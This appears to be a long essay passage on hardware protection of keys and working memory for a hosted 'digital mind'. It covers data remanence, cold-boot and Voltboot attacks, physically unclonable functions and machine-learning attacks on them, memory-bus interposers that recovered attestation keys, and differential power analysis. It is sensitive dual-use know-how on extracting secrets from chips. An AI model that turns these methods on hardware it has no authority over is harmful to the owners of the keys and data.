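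Both voltage attacks require access to the chip's power supply. In a module like the IBM 4758, the power wiring is inside the tamper mesh, so the attacker would have to get through the mesh first. The attacks are more worrying for a chip whose own sensors are its only protection.

Erasing a key can reveal information about it. If the circuit sets every bit to zero, the power it draws depends on how many bits were ones. Mitard and colleagues therefore recommend overwriting secrets with random values.

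### Keys burned into static memory

A static memory cell consists of two small circuits that hold each other in the same state. At power-up the cell settles into 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Holding the same bit for years changes the transistors slightly, and the cell may become more likely to settle into that bit at power-up.

Anderson and Kuhn (1997), in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, looked for this effect in a bank's security module from the late 1980s. Although its lid switches had cut the power to the key memory, the master keys were almost intact when the module started up again, with about 5 to 10 per cent of the bits wrong. Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* later rounded this to about 90 per cent of the bits recovered. The figure comes from one old device, and nobody else can check it because the bank did not let the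 researchers copy either the true keys or the burned-in ones.

The lid switches had worked as intended and the charge was gone, but traces of the key remained in the transistors themselves. The *Cautionary Note* says such traces can last for several days without power.

To prevent burn-in, a device can keep changing the value stored in each cell. Halderman and colleagues report that Peter Gutmann, a researcher on data deletion, suggested periodically moving keys to new locations. Another method is to invert the key every few seconds, swapping 0s and 1s, and record which version is current, so that each cell spends about half its time in each state. Both methods require few resources, and they are particularly important for a module that protects a mind, because its master key might stay the same for decades.

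### What cold does to memory

Dynamic memory, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. Static memory needs no refreshing, but after a power cut its bits also depend on charge, which takes time to leak away. Cold slows the leakage in both types of memory.

By the 1980s engineers knew that static memory could keep its contents for seconds or minutes after losing power if it was below about −20 °C, and some set their temperature alarms at that threshold. In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, Skorobogatov (2002) tested whether the threshold was still safe. He filled eight types of chip with all zeros or all ones, removed the power for a measured time, restored it and counted the surviving bits. He repeated this at temperatures down to about −50 °C, with the chip's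 power pin grounded or left unconnected.

Several of the chips kept their data dangerously long above −20 °C, so an alarm set at that temperature would not have protected them. Others had to be cooled to −50 °C before they held 80 per cent of their contents for a minute. Grounding the power pin, as the 4758 does when it erases its keys, shortened the retention time by a factor of about two to five at room temperature. Power consumption was the best predictor of retention time, and chips that drew less current while idle kept their data longer. Manufacturers don't control retention time, so a designer who tests one batch of chips can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

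Halderman and colleagues did the corresponding experiments on dynamic memory in 2008, using six computers made between 1999 and 2007. *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, by Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, reports more recent measurements of the static memory inside a microcontroller.

| Memory | Temperature | Result after power loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
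| Eight static chips, power pin grounded | Room temperature | Retention of 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds | Skorobogatov |
| The same chips, pin unconnected | Room temperature | Retention of 37 milliseconds to 13 seconds | Skorobogatov |
| Static memory in a microcontroller | Room temperature | Errors from about 14 milliseconds, total loss by about 45 | Hoque and colleagues |
| The same memory | −25 °C | Almost no loss after 600 milliseconds | Hoque and colleagues |
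| Dynamic memory in six computers | 25 to 44 °C | Total loss after 2.5 seconds to over a minute | Halderman and colleagues |
| Dynamic memory in four of them | −50 °C | At least 99.9 per cent correct after a minute | Halderman and colleagues |
| One dynamic memory module | Liquid nitrogen | Over 99.8 per cent correct after an hour | Halderman and colleagues |

Anderson writes that remanence seems to have become longer as chip features have shrunk, which would make the problem worse. More recently, Hoque and colleagues compared static chips with features of 250, 150 and 90 nanometres and found that the smallest lost its data fastest. Leakage probably explains both observations. In Hoque and colleagues' model, retention time is proportional to the charge in the cell divided by the leakage current, and leakage falls exponentially as the temperature drops. Smaller transistors can leak more, although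 low-power designs can reduce the leakage. Even 90 nanometres is an old process, so these experiments don't settle how the latest chips behave.

Halderman and colleagues used their measurements to develop the cold-boot attack. In its simplest form, the attacker restarts a running computer with a tiny program that copies whatever is still in memory. If the computer clears its memory at start-up, the attacker can cool the memory modules to about −50 °C with an upside-down can of dust-removing spray and move them to another machine. In one demonstration, the team cut the power to a laptop for less than a second without cooling the memory. Their software recovered the disk-encryption keys without errors and opened the disk in about 25 minutes.

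Newer memory systems scramble their data for electrical reasons, but according to *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025), this has not proved an effective defence. Secrets are safer in the processor's own static memory because they disappear sooner when the power is cut. However, *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes an attack called Voltboot that removes this advantage. The attacker feeds a steady voltage to the chip from outside, so the static memory keeps its contents when the rest of the machine loses power.

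### Radiation and flash

Ionising radiation can also burn data into memory. It leaves charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, and the amount trapped in each transistor depends on the voltage across it at the time, so the damage can follow the pattern of stored bits. As with ordinary burn-in, regularly inverting the key should even out the damage, including when the radiation is too weak to set off an alarm.

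Flash memory, used in drives and memory cards, traps charge to keep data for years without power. Erasing a cell removes most of the charge but may not remove all of it. Anderson's chapter reports that Skorobogatov found in 2005 how to extract data from the flash of microcontrollers after several erasures. Flash drives also spread writes across cells to limit wear, so a command to overwrite a key may write the new data to different cells and leave the old key intact. A master key should therefore never be in flash unencrypted, even briefly.

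### How many wrong bits protect a key

A partly wrong key can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose that each recovered bit is right with probability 0.9, that the errors are independent, and that the attacker doesn't know where they are. The uncertainty that remains about each bit, which information theory calls its entropy, is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

This leaves about 26 bits of uncertainty for a 56-bit key, the length used by the old DES cipher. The attacker typically has to try about 2^26 keys, or 70 million, starting with those that differ least from the recovered one. An ordinary computer can do that quickly. For a 256-bit key, the remaining uncertainty is 120 bits, or about 10^36 keys. Skorobogatov imagined an attacker with 10,000 computers, each testing a billion keys a second. Those computers would need about four million billion years.

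This margin shrinks fast as the attacker recovers more of the key. If 95 per cent of the recovered bits are right, a 256-bit key has only 73 bits of uncertainty left. The same computers would then need a little under 40 years, and a patient holder could buy more of them.

The calculation also assumes that the key is the only useful thing in memory, which often isn't true. The bank module that Anderson and Kuhn examined stored each DES key as eight bytes, with seven key bits and one parity bit in each. The parity bit, meant to catch accidental errors, makes the number of ones in the byte odd, so a single wrong bit can be detected. The module used pairs of DES keys, and Anderson and Kuhn estimated that without parity, an attacker would need about 2^50 operations to recover a pair with ten wrong bits. If no byte has more than one error, parity shows which ten bytes are wrong and leaves seven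 possibilities for each. The search then takes about 2^30 operations, roughly a million times fewer.

Encryption software often stores a key schedule, which helps an attacker even more. A cipher works in rounds, each with its own key derived from the main one, and software computes these round keys in advance to save time. In DES, each bit of the main key appears in about 14 of the 16 round keys. If each copy is right with probability 0.9, a majority vote among 14 copies is wrong about once in 10,000 times. The attacker can therefore recover all 56 bits correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, which removes nearly all of the 26 bits of uncertainty.

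AES, the modern standard, mixes the key's bits instead of repeating them. It expands a 256-bit key by a fixed rule into a schedule of 1,920 bits. If each bit of the schedule is correct with probability 0.9, it gives the attacker about 0.53 bits of information, so the whole schedule gives about 1,020 bits, four times as many as needed to identify the key. The 120 bits of uncertainty no longer protect the key, although the attacker still has to find an efficient way to calculate it.

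Halderman and colleagues found a way to correct errors in AES keys recovered from decayed memory. For 128-bit keys, their program took a fraction of a second to correct key schedules with 7 per cent of the bits decayed. With 15 per cent decayed, it corrected about half of the schedules within 30 seconds. They extended the method to 256-bit keys. It relies on nearly all decaying bits changing in a predictable direction, so burned-in keys, whose errors can go either way, might be harder to correct. The schedule's regular structure also helped them find the keys among gigabytes of other data.

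A module can avoid this problem by computing the round keys when it needs them and erasing them after use, though this is slower. It could also store 4,096 random bits instead of the key and calculate the key from all of them with a hash function, which gives an unrelated result if even one bit changes. An attacker who recovered 90 per cent of those bits correctly, without knowing which were wrong, would still face about 1,900 bits of uncertainty, so guessing the 256-bit key directly would be easier. The module would have more memory to erase, but only 512 bytes.

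### Destroying the chip

Another answer to remanence is to destroy the memory itself, as thermite does in some military devices. Petrie and Aarne list three ways for an AI chip to disable itself when someone tampers with it. Capacitors that charge during normal operation can release a voltage surge into critical circuits. Antifuses, tiny links that connect permanently under high voltage, can be scattered through the chip and triggered to make it unusable. Nanothermite, which burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it, can sit on the chip's surface. Capacitors would be fairly easy to add to existing hardware, while antifuses have to be designed into the chip and nanothermite is more experimental.

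These proposals are meant to stop the owner from using a chip in breach of an agreement. Making a chip unusable doesn't necessarily destroy its data. A voltage surge might burn out the circuits that read the memory but leave many of the cells intact, and an attacker with a good microscope could then examine them.

Anderson and Kuhn describe how the American military found a similar problem in a device for controlling nuclear weapons. The device, carried on airborne command posts, blew itself up if someone tampered with it, but tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived. Engineers rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart, so that no single fragment would contain both. For keys whose loss must be almost impossible, Anderson and Kuhn recommend adding explosives and a guard, though anyone holding a seized mind has already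 got past the guard.

A destructive response is most useful as a second step. The circuit should first erase the key electrically, which takes almost no time, and then destroy the chip to remove any traces of the key burned into its memory. If the destruction came first, the explosion or surge could disable the erasing circuit before it finished.

### The working state of a running mind

Erasing the master key protects encrypted data, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing with them, so some of a running mind's thoughts, memories and structure are unencrypted in the machine. In today's AI accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne, the model's weights and other working data are in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of dynamic memory close to the processor. If they are unencrypted there, a holder who reaches the memory before the data are lost can read them without the key.

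The usual defence is to encrypt the memory, as trusted execution environments do. *T-Edge* (2024) describes an encryption engine in the memory controller. Erasing the engine's key makes all memory outside the processor unreadable at once, provided the encryption doesn't have the weakness that the 2025 attacks exploited. But the processor's own registers and caches remain unencrypted, and across the thousands of processors a mind might need, they could hold a substantial part of its current state.

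Without such encryption, the machine would have to overwrite its working memory. If each processor had 100 gigabytes of memory and could write a terabyte per second, this would take a tenth of a second, about a million times as long as erasing the key, and the processor and its power supply would have to keep working throughout. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) investigates a faster method, in which special commands make a memory chip copy one row of meaningless data over many others at once. If the machine loses power without overwriting its memory, the results above suggest that much of the state could last for seconds, or for many minutes if the holder cools the memory first.

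The errors that appear as memory fades also protect a mind less well than a key. A key with one wrong bit is useless until someone corrects it. But when Halderman and colleagues stored a picture in dynamic memory and cut the power, the picture still looked almost perfect after five seconds, and traces of it were visible after five minutes. A copy of a mind with a few damaged connections might still be recognisably that mind, although some errors would do far more harm than others. Nobody has tested this with an emulated brain.

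The holder may want to alter the memory rather than take it away. Halderman and colleagues describe work by Chan and others, who restarted a running computer, altered selected parts of its memory and then returned it to what it had been doing. Someone could alter an unprotected mind in the same way, and it would carry on from the moment it was interrupted.

Pausing the mind beforehand would still leave it exposed, because a sleeping computer normally keeps its working data in memory. To protect the mind, the machine would have to encrypt the whole state before it stopped and then erase the key. It could do that before a planned move, but it wouldn't have time if a thief cut the power.

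## Keys derived from a device's own material

If the battery in a sealed module runs down, the alarm stops and the key disappears, so a mind in long-term storage could be lost. A physically unclonable function (PUF) makes the battery unnecessary. A PUF is a circuit or object with random manufacturing variations, which the device measures to obtain a value that no other device should share. The device computes its key from this measurement each time it starts, and stores no copy while the power is off. Someone who opens the device while it is off finds only the material it would have measured to compute the key.

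### A key from the way memory starts up

Manufacturers mostly use ordinary static memory for this. Most cells take the same value at nearly every power-up because the differences between their transistors are large enough to decide it. A few thousand cells therefore produce a pattern that stays roughly constant on one chip and differs from chip to chip. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues explain in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) that this memory is appealing because nearly every digital chip already contains it and the pattern holds up well across temperatures. The chip makers Microsemi and NXP announced products in early 2013.

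A roughly constant pattern can't serve directly as a key, because one wrong bit makes a key useless. When a chip restarts at room temperature, typically about 3 to 6 per cent of its cells differ from the first reading. Heat, cold and ageing raise the figure, and designers often allow for 15 per cent.

To cope with the errors, the device goes through enrolment at the factory. It reads its start-up pattern, generates a random secret, and encodes the secret with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so the device can correct errors later. It then combines the encoded secret with the pattern using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The device saves the result, called helper data, in ordinary permanent memory and erases everything else. The helper data can be public because someone who doesn't know the pattern can't recover the secret from it.

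Here is a small example, with a code that simply repeats each secret bit five times:

| Step | First five cells | Next five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 0 |
| Encoded secret | 11111 | 00000 |
| Start-up pattern at the factory | 10110 | 01101 |
| Helper data (XOR of the two rows above) | 01001 | 01101 |
| Start-up pattern years later | 10010 | 11111 |
| New pattern XOR helper data | 11011 | 10010 |
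| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |

Three of the ten cells changed, and the device still recovered both bits. But five cells per bit are too few in practice. If each cell is wrong with probability 0.1, a majority vote of five fails about 0.9 per cent of the time, so the device would recover a whole 256-bit secret on only about one start-up in nine. With 31 cells per bit, it would fail less than once in 500,000 start-ups. That takes 7,936 cells, or just under a kilobyte of memory.

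Repetition also leaks information if the cells favour one value. For example, if 55 per cent of them start as 1, an attacker who counts the ones in a group of 31 bits of helper data can guess the secret bit correctly about 71 per cent of the time. This works because the helper data are a copy of the cells' pattern if the secret bit is 0, and the pattern with every bit flipped if it is 1. Designers therefore use more efficient codes, collect more secret bits than the key needs, and put them all through a hash function, which condenses the uncertainty spread over many bits into a full-strength key.

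The key derived from the device's material can encrypt the mind's master key instead of serving as the master key itself. The encrypted master key can then stay in flash memory.

### Weak and strong

Engineers call the input to a PUF a challenge and its output a response. Rührmair and Holcomb, in an overview of the field, concentrate on two types, weak and strong. A weak PUF has very few challenges, often only one, and its responses stay inside the device. Static memory is the most common example. The word "weak" doesn't mean that the PUF is easy to break. A strong PUF has so many challenges that nobody could read out all the responses, and outsiders may be allowed to query it.

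A master key needs only a weak PUF. A strong one could help the mind's friends identify the hardware from a distance. Before any seizure, they would record a few thousand random challenges and the correct responses. Afterwards, they would send some of those challenges to any machine said to be running the mind. A different machine would have to guess the responses. But the check fails if the holder can predict them. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025), a review of 222 papers, gives a general reason to expect this: a limited number of components can't supply unlimited randomness.

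### Learning an arbiter PUF

The best-known strong PUF, the arbiter PUF, sends two signals at the same time through a chain of stages, typically 64. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap tracks. Manufacturing variation makes some tracks slightly faster than others, and a circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, about 2 × 10^19.

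The race is nevertheless easy to describe. Let cᵢ be +1 if stage i is straight and −1 if it is crossed, and let Dᵢ be the upper signal's lead when it reaches stage i. Crossing the tracks reverses the lead. The stage also adds a small delay difference of its own, which has one value when the tracks are straight and another when they cross. If aᵢ is the average of those two values and bᵢ is half the gap between them, then

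Dᵢ₊₁ = cᵢDᵢ + aᵢ + bᵢcᵢ.

Applying this through all n stages, and writing xᵢ for the product cᵢcᵢ₊₁…cₙ (with xₙ₊₁ = 1), gives the final lead:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁.

In this additive delay model, each weight wᵢ is bᵢ plus the previous stage's a. Manufacturing fixes the weights permanently, and anyone who knows the challenge can calculate every x. The attacker therefore has 65 unknown numbers to find, and each observed response reveals whether one known combination of them is positive or negative. The responses 1 and 0 lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and finding such a boundary from examples is one of the easiest problems in machine learning. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, does it well. Attackers have modelled a simple arbiter PUF from as few as 640 challenge-response pairs.

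### Combining several arbiters

Designers responded by running several arbiter chains on the same challenge and publishing only the XOR of their outputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. This makes the boundary no longer flat, and until 2015 many researchers believed that the difficulty of modelling such a device grew exponentially with the number of chains.

The evidence partly supports the security of XOR PUFs against attacks that use only the published responses. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reports logistic-regression attacks that needed 2.5 million challenge-response pairs for six chains, 10 million for seven and 40 million for eight. The attacks failed on nine chains with 100 million pairs and 48 hours of computing. This is weak evidence of security, because the number of pairs needed had grown fourfold with each added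 chain, so nine chains would have needed about 160 million. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* later reported attacks on XOR designs that needed a tenth as many pairs as earlier attacks.

Other attacks avoid most of the growth by modelling one chain at a time. In 2015, Becker showed how to do this by sending the same challenge repeatedly and noting whether the response changed. A chain's output is unstable when its two signals finish almost together, so a changing response indicates a near tie in at least one chain. Designers could block this attack by making the chains very reliable or by refusing repeated challenges.

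*Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gets round both defences. The attacker sends a random challenge and 16 neighbours, each differing from it in the sign of exactly one x value. Changing the sign of xᵢ shifts a chain's final lead by twice wᵢ, so it can reverse the result only if the race was already close. The share of neighbours that leave the response unchanged therefore shows roughly how close the race was. A search program then looks for a set of 65 weights whose predicted leads match those shares. It finds the weights of one chain, and further runs find the others. Even with 16 chains, a run took about 21 minutes on a laptop.

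The table puts their simulated attacks on noiseless 64-stage devices beside the logistic-regression results.

| Attack | Chains | Responses collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 2.5 million | 98 per cent of final outputs predicted; 90 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 40 million | 96 per cent of final outputs predicted; 90 per cent of attempts succeeded |
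| Logistic regression | 9 | 100 million | No usable model |
| Chosen challenges | 8 | 5.1 million | 95.8 to 98.0 per cent accuracy for each chain |
| Chosen challenges | 16 | 8.5 million | 93.6 to 94.8 per cent accuracy for each chain |
| Chosen challenges combined with logistic regression | 10 | 3.4 million | 93 per cent of final outputs predicted |

The accuracy reported for 16 chains is for each chain separately, so the result is less complete than it looks. If 16 models are each right 94 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the XOR of their predictions is right only about 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. An attacker would have to refine the models before impersonating the device. The combined attack on ten chains is more convincing because it predicts the final output. Sayadi and colleagues also validated their method on XOR arbiters in a real programmable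 chip.

Researchers have broken more elaborate designs within a few years. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers proposed the interpose PUF in 2018 and broke it in 2020, and broke a feed-forward design from 2020 in 2024. Such designs often pass the standard randomness tests, but those tests are poor predictors of whether a machine can learn them. Fei and colleagues want to replace this trial and error with a calculation of the limit on what any learning method could achieve. They consider all the devices that could have produced the responses seen so far and estimate how consistently those devices would give the same next response. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports an attack's accuracy also report how many challenge-response pairs it needed.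 Ferens and colleagues found many designs with no known attack but none that combined a formal proof of security with a practical implementation.

Friends who want to recognise a mind's hardware are probably better off with an ordinary digital signature, made with a key that the device derives from a weak PUF.

### Copying a chip's start-up pattern

Machine learning is no use against static memory because each cell starts up more or less independently, so knowing some cells reveals little about the rest. An attacker has to get at the chip itself. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, did this and made a physical copy. They used a focused ion beam to trim transistors in a second chip's memory cells, biasing each cell towards the value that the original produced. When powered up, the clone gave a response identical to the original's. *Invasive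 PUF Analysis*, a set of slides by members of the same team (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), describes the edited memory as fully functional, so it could still store data normally.

This was a proof of concept on the team's own test design, and editing thousands of cells would be slow. But a holder who wants the key doesn't need a clone. Once they have read the original chip's start-up pattern, they can combine it with the public helper data and compute the key on any computer. A clone is useful mainly for fooling a system that checks for a genuine chip.

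Reading the pattern turned out to be easier than PUF theory suggests. Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing its start-up pattern, whereas the theory assumes that tampering alters the device and so destroys the response. They see a conflict between manufacturers' promises of reliability and tamper resistance, because a response that survives heat, cold and voltage changes is likely to survive an intruder as well.

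A dishonest manufacturer could also use the ageing of transistors to decide a customer's key in advance. The same slow change that burned a bank's master key into its memory can shift the value a cell tends to take at start-up. Ferens and colleagues describe work from 2023 by Duan and Sai, who aged cells deliberately to control the pattern of these values and also proposed a countermeasure.

### A mesh that supplies the key

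A start-up pattern doesn't show whether somebody has opened the box around the chip. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a box that is itself the PUF. Its cover is a sheet of ordinary commercial flexible printed circuit, 14 centimetres square. Two layers of copper tracks zigzag across the sheet, 16 tracks in each layer, with a thin plastic film between them. Each upper track crosses each lower track about 1,800 times, and every crossing forms a tiny capacitor. Etching leaves the copper slightly uneven, so the capacitance varies unpredictably across the 256 pairs of tracks.

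Some of that variation affects a whole batch, so an attacker might estimate it from other covers. The circuit under the cover removes this shared variation by measuring differences between neighbouring pairings, which gives 128 values. Across 115 covers, these values had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10^-15 farads), less than a thousandth of the capacitance of one pairing. The noise in a single reading was about 1.7 femtofarads. After the circuit averages ten readings and rounds each value to one of 40 levels, an attacker who knows the design but not the particular cover faces about 4.2 bits of uncertainty per value, or 535 bits in all.

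When the power comes on, the device first checks every track for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the capacitances, which takes about 0.4 seconds, corrects the errors, derives the key and decrypts its data. From then on the same mesh works as a conventional alarm, and an intrusion makes the device erase what it has decrypted. While the power is off, the holder can drill without setting off an alarm, but drilling changes the capacitances, so the device will compute a different key the next time it starts.

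Measuring capacitance also makes repairs harder to hide. An attacker who cuts a track in a resistance-sensing mesh can bridge the gap with a resistor of the right value. But the capacitances are very small and depend on whatever is near the tracks, including the grounded shields above and below them, so removing part of a shield can be enough to spoil the measurement.

Hardware without a battery would also protect a digital mind from the false alarms that cold can trigger in battery-backed modules, which manufacturers usually ship in insulated boxes with gel packs. Lasting damage to the cover would still destroy the key. Immler and colleagues attributed a few odd readings to tiny cracks in the copper where they had bent the cover's flaps.

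### Telling a drill from a warm day

The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, so a hole 300 micrometres across cannot fit between two tracks. Immler and colleagues chose that diameter because it matches the finest mesh they knew of in commercial products, and because a useful attack probably needs a bigger hole. A drill bit can reach only about 15 times its diameter, so a bit of that size reaches about 4.5 millimetres, while the circuit board lies 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface. The researchers drilled various kinds of holes through several covers and then tried to repair the damage.

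*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyses measurements from these covers and states that the mesh reliably detects holes of 250 to 300 micrometres. A hole that size destroys at least two tracks, and in a related envelope that wraps round the whole device, it destroys about 80 of an estimated 560 bits. Lasers can make holes a few tens of micrometres wide, which might escape detection, but an attacker would still have to get a tool through them. The finest probing needles on sale have tips only 3.3 to 5 millimetres long with thicker shafts behind them, so a needle with a longer tip could remove this obstacle.

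Temperature is harder to deal with. When Garb and colleagues compared readings at 60 °C with readings at 20 °C, most values had moved by up to 9 femtofarads and the worst by about 20. The 40 levels are 6.7 femtofarads apart, so heat alone can shift a value by one to three levels. The error correction has to undo such shifts, or the device won't start on a hot day. But drilling a hole also shifts values, and a code strong enough to correct for heat may also correct for the hole, so that the device still produces the key after an attack.

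Drilling and heating cause different errors. After the circuit removes the average shift from each group of tracks, drilling widens the spread of the values by about 10.5 femtofarads, while heating widens it by 2.8. Drilling also scrambles the values in the groups it hits and leaves the others mostly unchanged. A simple remedy from earlier work is to correct only small shifts to adjacent levels.

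Garb and colleagues went further by adapting an idea from the 1970s about wiretapped telephone lines. If an eavesdropper's line is noisier than the intended listener's, the sender can encode a message so that only the intended listener can decode it. For an enclosure, the intact mesh corresponds to the listener's line, and the drilled mesh to the eavesdropper's. The code puts random values in the symbols that would survive both heat and drilling, and puts the secret in those that would survive heat but not drilling.

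In simulations with eight levels per value, an undamaged mesh failed to reproduce a 306-bit secret about four times in a million attempts, while an attacker who had drilled through it still faced 100 bits of uncertainty. The design works between 5 and 35 °C. Also using less dependable symbols would raise the attacker's uncertainty to 163 bits, but the device would often fail to start. A version with 32 levels and less stored correction data left the attacker with only 57 bits of uncertainty. Skorobogatov's 10,000 imaginary computers would need about four billion years to search 100 bits and about four hours to search 57.

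A range of 5 to 35 °C suits a server room, but a seized machine in a van may get colder or hotter than that. In this design, if the recovered key fails to decrypt the stored data, the device treats the failure as an attack and triggers zeroization. A legitimate start-up in freezing weather could therefore trigger it too. A module protecting a digital mind should check its own temperature first and wait until it is warm enough to recover the key.

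Immler and colleagues aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, below the level 4 that the best battery-powered envelopes reached.

### Where the key goes after the measurement

All these schemes protect the key best while the machine is switched off. Once the device has measured itself, the response is ordinary data. It passes along wires and through registers and becomes a key that the processor has to hold for as long as it is decrypting anything. Helfmeier and colleagues point out that an attacker can read the response from those registers with fine probes, or image the memory holding it with a laser. The attacker can also ignore the key and tap the data after it is decrypted. They conclude that the PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation" against somebody with that equipment.

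An undamaged PUF produces its key whenever it has power, so anyone who holds a mind's hardware can generate the key by switching the machine on. A static-memory PUF in an unprotected chip then has little further protection. An enclosure PUF is better protected, because the holder must either reach the registers through a mesh that is now powered and monitored, or damage the mesh first and lose the key. Even so, Immler and colleagues assume that a perfect attacker would drill at the right spot and take the raw measurements from the chip that processes them, so they want that chip to have its own defences.

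### What "unclonable" means

The "unclonable" in "physically unclonable function" (PUF) refers to a limit of manufacturing, not a law of nature. Ferens and colleagues write that manufacturers can't control the random variations "with current manufacturing technologies", which may stop being true as those technologies improve. The law that forbids copying an unknown quantum state doesn't apply to a PUF, because its response is a string of ordinary bits that anyone who has read it can copy.

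Few people have tested this claim. Of the modelling attempts in the review, about 89 per cent used machine learning and only about 3 per cent were invasive. Some of the invasive attempts succeeded, so there are probably few known clones partly because few people have tried to make them.

A copy doesn't have to be perfect. A device never gets exactly the same reading twice, so it has to be designed to accept readings that are merely close, and it will accept a clone that is equally close. A copy of the capacitive mesh would have to match 128 values to within a few femtofarads. That would be very hard to etch in copper, but a circuit that imitated the values electrically would also work. Static memory is easier to copy closely enough. With 31 cells for each secret bit, a clone with a tenth of its cells wrong, scattered at random, would almost always produce exactly the right key.

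## Reading a chip without setting off its alarms

A chip has to hold a key while using it, whether the device stores the key in battery-backed memory or derives it from the device's own material. Pay-TV pirates, makers of compatible printer cartridges and university researchers have found many ways to read secrets out of chips, often without triggering a sensor.

Some of these attacks need a running chip. The attacker may measure the power it draws, record the light it gives off, or make it skip an instruction. In others, the attacker reads the stored bits of an unpowered chip under an electron microscope. Erasing the key when the power fails stops only the attacks on unpowered chips, and only if every copy of the key is in memory that needs power. A key in flash memory or fuses is vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

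### Tapping the wires to the memory

A server's processor exchanges data with separate memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer to tap those wires without touching the processor, even though the processor encrypted everything it sent.

The cheapest attack was Battering RAM. KU Leuven said its researchers' interposer cost less than €50 and works on Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. According to *TEE Anchor*, the interposer makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives the attacker another route to protected data. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after an earlier attack by the same team, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the interposer evades the start-up check for duplicate addresses.

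WireTap only records the traffic. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap recovered an Intel machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Both attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail then extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, needed to watch only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number k each time. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

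s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n.

Here h is a hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

The software processes k a few bits at a time, using each group to look up an entry in a table. With five-bit groups, the table has 32 entries and a 256-bit k takes 52 look-ups. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can tell from the bus traffic which entry the processor fetched each time, and so read off k. The method also recovered signing keys from a protected AMD machine whose software took the same time for every key, a defence against timing attacks.

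Earlier work put the cost of a set-up for tapping the bus at about $170,000, but TEE.fail needed $1,000 or less. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Someone with physical possession of the machine can usually get that control.

Intel and AMD treated Battering RAM, like TEE.fail, as out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel pointed to a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors that might help, and urged customers to guard their machines. The Battering RAM team confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. Schneier objected that these protections are supposed to defend against physical access. Chuang and colleagues partly side with the makers, whose documents assume a data centre with a trustworthy operator, but many customers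 bought the processors so they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Given the makers' reply, someone deciding where to run a digital mind can't rely on these processors alone to protect it from whoever holds the machine.

Some customers now check that a machine is in a trusted data centre before sending it secrets. That could stop a mind's friends from sending new keys to a seized machine, but it wouldn't protect the keys already there. A better remedy would be to encrypt the same data differently each time it is written to memory, as Intel's earlier consumer chips did. But those chips protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped the feature so that its server chips could protect a terabyte.

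### Measuring power and radiation

A chip draws slightly more current when processing some values than others. Smartcard makers had known since the 1980s that these differences could reveal a key. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, an efficient way to extract keys from them. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson's textbook chapter, every smartcard then on the market was highly vulnerable, and the industry lost about two years developing defences.

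The attacker records the chip's power use while it encrypts many different inputs, then works out the key one byte at a time. For each of the 256 possible values of a byte, the attacker predicts one bit of an intermediate result for every recording, sorts the recordings by that bit and compares the averages of the two groups. If the guess is wrong, the groups are more or less random, so their averages are nearly equal. If it is right, the averages differ at the moment when the chip handles that bit. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so the attacker tests 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256.

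Averaging N recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √N. To detect a difference of size δ in noise of size σ, an attacker needs roughly (σ/δ)² recordings. If the difference is a hundredth the size of the noise, that is about 10,000 recordings.

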